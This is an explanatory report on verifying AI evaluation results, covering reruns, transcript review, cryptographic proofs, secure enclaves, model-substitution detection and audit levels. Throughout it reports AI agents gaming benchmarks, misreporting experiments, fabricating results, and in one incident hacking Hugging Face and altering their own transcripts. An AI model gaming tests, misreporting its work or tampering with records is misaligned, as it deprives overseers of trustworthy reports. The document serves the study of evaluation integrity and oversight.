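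Other evidence does suggest misattribution. Many of the matches were to closely related results, such as the same error measure for a different version of the method. The benchmark's official judge also found hard-coded values in only 1% of the relevant checks, but mismatches between the paper and the code in 52%. Misattribution is probably common, though its exact share is uncertain.

A language model is a more lenient checker than the fixed rules. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable claims but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the fixed rules. Among claims not used to tune the methods, the model and the rules both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the fixed rules to certify claims where possible and the model to sort the rest for human review.

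The checker's results also suggest a gap in the official judging. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's claims and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. One of those seven, Claude Opus 5.5, had 14% of its claims certified, although the judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its headline results more carefully than the rest, which the judge could have missed because it checked the sources of only two or three numbers per paper.

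Agents could avoid most misattribution by inserting numbers into a paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. Some systems already check numbers as the agent works. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes one whose provenance check rejected a number only once in 36 runs. This suggests that the system rarely invents numbers, but the check would miss misattributed ones if it only confirms that a number appeared in the program's output.

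Tracing also relies on honest files. If an agent saved an invented result under a clear label, the checker would certify it.

### When two judges disagree

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and criteria as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. Opus passed 12 papers, compared with six for Astra. It passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed.

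Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because each judge agreed with itself on at least 93% of the criteria when it graded a paper again. The two judges agreed with each other on 81% of the integrity criteria. A paper had to meet about 18 of these criteria to pass, so a judge that is slightly more lenient on each one passes many more papers. If a paper had an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, it would meet them all 22% of the time. With a 96% chance on each, it would meet them all 48% of the time.

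Claude might have favoured its own model family. With Claude as the judge, the share of criteria that Anthropic's agents failed fell from 16.7% to 8.1%, a larger drop in percentage points than for other companies' agents. But the difference between companies was not statistically significant, and the failure rate of OpenAI's agents fell by a larger proportion, from 3.5% to 1.3%. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody has asked experts to settle the disputed verdicts, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

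### How many experiments to rerun

A rerun tests a number without relying on the agent's saved results. Because reruns are expensive, a checker may be able to afford only a sample. If a share *f* of the claims is false and the checker picks *k* claims at random, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one false claim is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Share of claims that are false | Chance of catching one in 10 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
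|---|---|---|
| 21% (the average that FabScore found) | 91% | 13 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 0.4% (FabScore's result for the FARS system) | 4% | 748 |

When the fraction *f* of claims that are wrong is small, about 3/*f* claims must be rerun for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Spot checks therefore quickly catch systems that make frequent errors but provide little information about those that rarely do. Each FARS paper contained about 45 claims, which is far too few to measure that system's error rate even if all of them were rerun.

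The calculation assumes that the author can't influence which claims the checker picks. An author who knows the choice in advance can make sure that those numbers are right. If the checker replaces every claim that can't be rerun with one that can, an author can also protect a false result by withholding its dataset. *Beyond the Text* avoids this by counting a claim as supported only if a rerun matches it.

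False claims also cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. FabScore found fabrication in 48% of its papers, so rerunning ten claims from one randomly chosen paper has at most a 48% chance of catching any. Drawing the ten claims from the whole collection gives the formula's 91%, but a single catch is then little evidence about any other paper. If one script produced a whole table, rerunning that script tests every number in the table, so it makes more sense to sample scripts than numbers.

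A rerun can also miss a false claim. If a rerun exposes one with probability *s*, the chance that *k* reruns catch at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *sf*)^*k*. With *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.21, ten reruns succeed 67% of the time, compared with 91% if reruns never missed. The same reasoning applies to reviewing transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people notice 80% of faults and a model notices 50%. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, a person would then have to read about 75 transcripts without finding a fault, and a model about 120.

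An honestly reported score can still differ from a rerun. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between a reported score and a rerun has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. A checker who wants to accept 95% of honest results must therefore allow a gap of about 5.5 points. Reporting only the best of ten runs would usually go undetected, because it raises the score by only about 3 points on average. With a 5% false-alarm rate per claim, rerunning ten claims from an honest paper would produce at least one mismatch 40% of the time, so a checker who finds a single mismatch should do more reruns before making an accusation.

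### Why reruns fail

Often nobody can repeat the original run. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that 83% of the AI research systems it surveyed released code, but only 38% released random seeds and records of their runs. A seed fixes the random choices in a program, so without it a rerun may give a different number even if the original was genuine.

Replaying saved outputs is easier than rerunning an experiment, but it tests less. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) explains that a replay confirms that the recorded data lead to the reported number, but doesn't test whether a new experiment would produce similar data. Through new runs, the study found that a published paper on MMD-FUSE, a statistical test, stated a temperature setting that the paper's released code did not use. The study counted this discrepancy as inconclusive, not as a violation, because no rule fixed in advance covered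 it.

AI agents could make reruns cheaper, but they aren't yet reliable enough for a failed rerun to be strong evidence against a claim. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and software on 93 tasks based on published scientific claims. The best combination fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks, and 71 tasks were not fully reproduced by any. If an agent succeeded on 14% of true claims and never on false ones, its failure on a claim with a 20% chance of being false would raise that chance to only about 23%. Turning a published claim into working code is harder than running code that came with a paper, so agents may do better at ordinary reruns.

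An agent can also misreport its reproduction of an experiment. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a separate AI auditor that traces each reproduced value to its output file, the record of the run and the script that generated it. The auditor also compares timestamps to check whether the run came before the number. It can invalidate a result only if it cites specific evidence and shows that the fault affected the measurement, and if its objection survives an attempt to refute it.

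### Code that runs but doesn't test the claim

An experiment can give exactly the same numbers when rerun and still use a faulty method. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, had an AI system reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods. The code ran robustly in 93% of the attempts, but 17 of the 30 reproductions had at least one methodological fault. In 12 of them, the fault affected the method, the experimental procedure or the conclusion, and the other five were incomplete.

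| Method | What the agent did | Why the result didn't test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM, a way of generating images | Never ran DDPM, the older method | The claim was that DDIM is faster than DDPM |
| SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images | Never ran the competing methods, and concluded that SimCLR beat chance | The claim was that SimCLR beats earlier methods |
| PEGASUS, a text-summarising model | Trained it from scratch on 50,000 examples | The claim depended on a model already trained on far more text |
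| PPO, a way of learning by trial and error | Completed none of nine runs with simulated robots, and claimed success from a simple balancing game | The claim was about continuous control, which the game doesn't involve |

A DDIM script that produces the same output when rerun would pass a spot check, but the matching output would not be evidence that DDIM is faster than DDPM.

These faults can make a method look better or worse than it is. The agent's report on PPO claimed a success that never happened, while its version of PEGASUS scored 55% below a rival method that the original had beaten. Someone who trusted the PEGASUS result would wrongly conclude that the published paper was false.

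Limited computing power probably caused many of the failures. The plan for one reproduction allowed 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor and specified a reduced-scale experiment from the start. Yu and colleagues sorted the faults automatically by searching for phrases such as "from scratch", so the counts are approximate.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to write down the claim, datasets, competing methods and essential parts of the code before the agent starts. The system then compares the numbers with the original paper, has a language model review the logic of the experiment, and searches the code for the essential parts. Removing the instructions for the numerical comparison lowered the average quality score of 44.2 by only 0.7 points, while removing those for the logic review lowered it by 5.5. They infer that matching numbers is a poor safeguard on its own. This evidence is indirect,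 because the experiment measured how the instructions affected the agent's work, not how many faults each check caught.

### Searching transcripts with models

A transcript can reveal shortcuts that the final score does not show. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to search 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks for such shortcuts. The model had to establish that the benchmark left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the scoring program rewarded the result. Opening a hidden answer file did not count if the agent did not use it.

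The search flagged 67% of the successful runs on the Frontier Science benchmark, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for the others. Rates on most of the other benchmarks were much lower, and five had no cases.

Mohl and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for finding transcripts in which an agent had access to the answer. Human reviewers then graded a sample of 333 transcripts.

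| Model and study | Share of real cases it caught | Share of clean transcripts it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Shao and colleagues) | 76% (29 of 38) | 17% (2 of 12) |
| GPT-5.4 (Mohl and colleagues) | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Mohl and colleagues) | 42% | 5% |

Shao and colleagues report that 94% of the flags in their test were correct, but more than two-thirds of the runs involved copying. If only 5% had, about one flag in five would have been correct at the same error rates. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 honest runs.

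Different models can also give very different estimates from the same transcripts. If a model catches a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly flags a share *a* of the clean ones, and it flags a share *r* overall, the true rate is

(*r* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

With a true rate of about 17%, GPT-5.4 would flag 25% of transcripts and Sonnet 4.6 would flag 11%. An evaluator who knows each model's error rates can recover the 17% from either figure. But Mohl and colleagues found that the error rates changed a lot between benchmarks. GPT-5.4, for example, mistook ordinary messages from a simulated customer for leaked information.

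Two models can agree and both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled some of the runs, mostly difficult ones, and where the models agreed on these, their verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases. The models' accuracy on ordinary runs is probably higher. Model judges seem to do best on short, clear tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses on unambiguous programming-contest problems, but says that larger programs are probably harder to judge.

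With error rates like these, evaluators can use models to find suspicious runs but need people to confirm them. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a study in which agents wrote programs to solve logic problems, followed this approach. One review searched the transcripts for internet use and other violations, and another examined the submitted code. Each flagged four runs, with one in common, so either review alone would have missed three of the seven. A second model and human reviewers confirmed all seven. The researchers threw out those runs, repeated them and found no violations in the new ones. They also spot-checked several runs that neither review had flagged, which can reveal violations the models missed.

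Some shortcuts look like good programming. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for a warm-up and the timed run. The agent's program stored its answers during the warm-up and looked them up in the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing answers is a standard way to make programs faster, so a reviewer would have to know how the test worked to see that the time was meaningless.

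## Can an evaluation result carry its own proof?

Tracing a number or searching a transcript requires files that a company may refuse to share. Developers keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret because they are valuable and open to misuse. Evaluators keep test questions secret so that nobody can train on them. Outsiders still want to confirm that the named model got the reported score on the named test.

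Ordinary testing requires either the evaluator or the developer to reveal a secret. If the evaluator sends questions through the developer's API, the interface programs use to query a model, the developer can read them. If the evaluator runs the model itself, the developer has to hand over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

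### Fixing the model and the test in advance

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a file *m*, a company picks a random number *r* and publishes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the two together. Later it reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) states that the published value must reveal nothing about the file, and that the company must be unable to reveal a different file that matches it. The random number keeps the file secret. Without it, someone could discover a committed benchmark score by hashing all 1,001 values from 0.0% to 100.0%.

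A developer can commit to its weights, and an evaluator to its questions and scoring code. If they post signed commitments in a public log that allows only additions, neither can later replace a file without detection. But the log can't show that a file was accurate when it was committed. If an agent altered its transcript before the evaluator committed to it, the log preserves the altered version.

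The developer also has to commit to a model before it sees the test. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the audit questions can construct training data that make a model pass. One such model scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, and the developer deployed the same model it had submitted. Six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing the committed model on data the developer hasn't seen, which rules out public benchmarks and questions the developer learned in earlier audits.

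### Proving a score without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that a model with a certain hash gives certain answers to certain questions, and the secret is the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general system that works in four steps:

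1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that hold only if every step of the calculation is right. It also creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and saves the answers.
3. It generates a proof for each answer, including the hash of the weights, and publishes the proofs together. It can publish the answers too, or add a further proof that reveals only the overall score.
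4. A user who later doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same hash produced it.

These proofs were quick to check but very slow to generate. For a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters, a proof covering a single token took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) to generate and under 3 seconds to check. Proving the results of a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each answered with one token, would therefore take 32 days on one machine.

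Proofs have become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a proof with zkLLM, another 2024 system, on a model 28,000 times larger than that nanoGPT. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 graphics processor (GPU) can prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours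 to prove the same number of tokens from the same model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for models of about 32 billion parameters. Proving a response takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, so a test with 500 such requests would cost about $32. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, so for now the system suits models whose weights are already public.

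At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about 33 hours to get through the 13-million-token evaluation that *Transect* describes, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. But FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens of context, and a long agent run needs far more. The proof also covers only the model's output, so the agent's tools and the scoring program would need separate evidence.

The proofs from FlashProve and Sable also cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary with the software and the number of requests processed together. A proof needs exact steps, so both systems use a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions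 of two newer models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points lower than the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Small differences add up over a long reply. If two versions of a model agree on each token 93% of the time, they agree on 100 tokens in a row less than 0.1% of the time. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position, which fits this estimate. For a proven score to apply to what customers use, the company would have to sell the whole-number version too.

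In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to prove that replies came from ordinary floating-point models, including replies with random word choice. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the proofs keep the weights secret is incomplete.

Even with a valid proof, the customer needs to get the model's hash from someone other than the company being examined. Anthropic also warns that FlashProve's paper, its formal security proofs and its running code may not describe exactly the same system. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs as a product.

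### Running the test inside protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the evaluator, but the developer still sees the questions, because it has to run them. A secure enclave can protect both the model and the questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it is running, which produces a signed statement called an attestation.

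Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to run benchmarks:

1. The enclave starts from public software, creates a new encryption key and issues an attestation that covers both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score. A second attestation ties the score to hashes of the model, questions and code.
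4. That attestation goes into a public log. Users can later connect to an enclave that refuses to load a model with a different hash.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors because its enclaves couldn't use a GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The model also had to be quantized (its weights stored less precisely to save memory), which partly explains why it scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU.

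Enclaves on GPUs avoid most of the extra computing. Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, used one to test Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these questions before. The researchers reported that the enclave added less than 5% to the computing required. A 2024 trial by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

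Each side also needs to know what the other's code will do inside the enclave, because a hidden program could copy out the questions. The method lets a company black out parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that can't send data anywhere. Google found that rewriting its code to meet this condition would take too much work. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute that took part, accepted the arrangement even though nobody could inspect all of the code for it.

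Anyone who relies on an enclave must trust that the chip is secure and that its manufacturer isn't colluding with the cloud provider. In this trial Google developed the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that signed and verified the attestation, so the result still depended heavily on trusting Google. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware, which would make a false score harder to produce. But it would also make the model and the questions easier to steal, since breaking any one enclave would expose them.

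| System | Largest language model | Cost | What a checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | The proof software and the source of the model's hash |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times normal GPU time | The same |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times normal running time | The same |
| *Attestable Audits* | 8 billion parameters, quantized | About 48 times the GPU price | Amazon, which supplied the enclave |
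| *Double Blind Evals* | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% more computing | Intel, Nvidia and Google |

### When the model tested is not the model served

Customers may get a different model from the one that was tested. Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download in a leaderboard. A company that hosts other developers' models can also save money by secretly serving a smaller or quantized model in place of the advertised one. If researchers run a benchmark through that host, the advertised model will probably look weaker than it is.

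Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well an outsider could detect such a substitution.

| Test | What it can detect | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on writing style | Unrelated models (about 98% accuracy) and different sizes in one family (about 80%) | Quantization, which reduces accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Often the model family | A hidden instruction to give another name |
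| Compare many replies with those of a trusted copy | Some substitutions for larger models | Mixing genuine and substitute replies |
| Compare the probabilities given to each token | More than text alone reveals | A host that doesn't provide the probabilities |

Mixing makes substitution harder to detect. If a host uses the substitute for a share *ρ* of requests, any difference in the average reply shrinks to *ρ* times its full size, while the random variation stays about the same. A test that compares averages then needs about 1/*ρ*² times as many replies, or about 100 times as many if 10% are substituted.

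A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The benchmark score would then be accurate for a model that customers rarely get.

*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts also complicate detection. They choose their own randomness settings and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them, so an auditor who compares a host with a single reference set-up may mistake these choices for fraud. The paper's test needs only the text of the replies from the host, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights to calculate how likely that model was to write them, so outsiders can't use the test to check a closed model.

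*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to distinguish model substitution from changed settings. The test flagged 78% of complete substitutions and only 8% of cases where the same model ran with slightly different randomness. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the host had changed only how much reasoning the model did. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the host about its settings, not proof of fraud.

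Proofs and attestations offer stronger evidence, because a customer can compare the hash of the model that answered with the hash in the evaluation. Proving every reply would take too much computation, so South and colleagues suggest random challenges. If a host substitutes 2% of replies, 149 challenges give a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, by the same calculation as for rerunning claims. *TOPLOC* describes a method that needs less computation, in which the host keeps a compact record of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, but the checker needs a copy of the model.

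### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an AI system's output can carry its own proof. In the programming language Lean, an author writes out a theorem and its proof in full formal detail, and a program checks every step. Anyone can repeat the check, so there is no need to trust the author, whether a person or a model. A benchmark score, by contrast, describes what happened in a particular run, so checking it requires evidence about that run.

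On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to open problems in mathematics and computer science. A day later it withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two related manuscripts. OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and fix a citation. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only the errors found within a day.

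About 42% of OpenAI's main results had a formal version checked in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI told Retraction Watch that it had published about 50% of the results without full verification, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, considered seven relevant and found only one that Lean had verified.

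Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign, so the faulty argument can't have passed a complete check. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

A proof that Lean accepts is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If an author forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof, and anyone who read only the title would think the conjecture had been solved. An expert therefore has to read the statement, its definitions and any added assumptions, but can skip the proof, which may be thousands of lines long.

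A proof can also be correct but not new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions unknown to the person who runs a website about the problems. Checking those solutions in Lean would not have shown that they already existed.

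A Lean file also doesn't record how much people helped. OpenAI says most of the 722 manuscripts came from one fixed procedure, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people edited for readability. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can't check whether any prompt supplied a key idea. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose prompts.

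How a model reaches a proof affects what can be inferred from the proof about the model's ability. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (2026), a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of these results. For its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing. Lean can check both kinds of proof equally well, but only the single-agent proofs suggest what one agent can do in a few hours.

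OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most announcements of AI achievements don't include the number of problems attempted. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems.

### Withheld runs and flawed tests

A company can choose which valid proofs to publish. If it runs ten attested tests of one model and releases only the best score, every attestation is genuine, but luck still inflates the published score. Requiring companies to register each run in a public log before it starts would expose missing results. But a company could still run a public benchmark privately, perhaps on dozens of versions of a model, and register a test only for the best one. Secret questions that each company can attempt only once would prevent this.

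A valid proof is also not evidence that the test measures the ability in question. A Berkeley team built agents that exploited benchmarks to get near-perfect scores without solving the tasks. Every one of those scores could have received a genuine attestation, because the stated program would have run on the stated files and produced the stated number. Secrecy can make such faults harder to find, because evaluators often find them by reading transcripts, and an enclave that releases only an overall score hides the transcripts.

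An auditor needs access to a company's internal records to find out whether it has withheld runs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for such audits. They judge that the top two, including the only level that would rule out significant deception, are not yet feasible.

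## Which institutional safeguards have been proposed, and which are law?

Most AI companies that let outsiders examine their internal records do so voluntarily and set the terms themselves. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws against some kinds of false information about AI, and US authorities have used older laws against companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

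### Four levels of audit

The length of an audit and the access the company allows limit what an auditor can find. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
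| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, interviews with staff | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
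| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways of evading inspection |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, the auditor checks that the model under examination is the one customers get and repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, which can expose a score that came from the best of many runs. Both levels can find mistakes but can't reliably find fraud.

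Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. A leading company could be defined as one that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

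They also argue that auditors should examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A company might control its public chatbot well while its staff use a riskier model internally. A finding can also go out of date when the company gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter.

The lead author works for AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in Google's enclave trial, and several co-authors work for organisations that test models. They therefore stand to benefit from more audits, but they openly acknowledge that the cheaper levels of audit can establish little.

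### What evaluators have to agree to

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave three very different estimates of the model's ability, was close to level 1. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and gave METR API access to the model, the model's unedited reasoning, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication.

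METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it was free to publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

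These terms were still better than METR's earlier ones. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. In those early pilots, it had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and too little access to evaluate the models properly.

A right to block a report affects readers differently from a right to change it. Suppose an evaluator reports a problem 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A clean report is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely when there is no problem as when there is one.

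If the company can block reports but not alter them, and blocks only bad ones, a published clean report is still 4.5 times as likely when there is no problem as when there is one. If it blocks every bad report, a missing report is itself a warning, because it is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely when there is a problem. Readers can use this only if they know that an assessment took place, so it helps if companies announce assessments before they begin.

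If the company can instead get one in five bad reports softened into clean ones, every clean report becomes weaker evidence. The ratio becomes (0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.92/0.36, or about 2.6.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in hacking Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to investigate and published their report on 26 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

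METR had already set out what such an investigation would need (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*), but the investigators got only part of it.

| What METR thought investigators would need | What they had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
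| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the unreleased model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. In response to other feedback from OpenAI, the investigators made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone.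 They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

OpenAI also chose the evidence at first. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion, which could easily miss agents that behaved differently. They later received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. To check this set, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This is a good test of a company-supplied sample, although OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

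Six days was far too short to read the transcripts. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

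Critics object that OpenAI set the terms and limited the work to about a week of a two-month episode. Some also argue against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and can decide whether to invite the same people back. The investigators reply that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and that OpenAI twice invited them back when their data proved inadequate. Both visits led them to revise the report substantially.

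Both sides have a point, because the two complaints concern different parts of the report. The evidence for what happened that week is fairly strong, since the investigators read raw records and published damaging findings, including that some agents had altered their own transcripts. But the report offers little evidence about whether OpenAI's models generally behave this way, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that question.

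### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access employees have. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI safety. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. This arrangement is much closer to level 2 than METR's test in June was.

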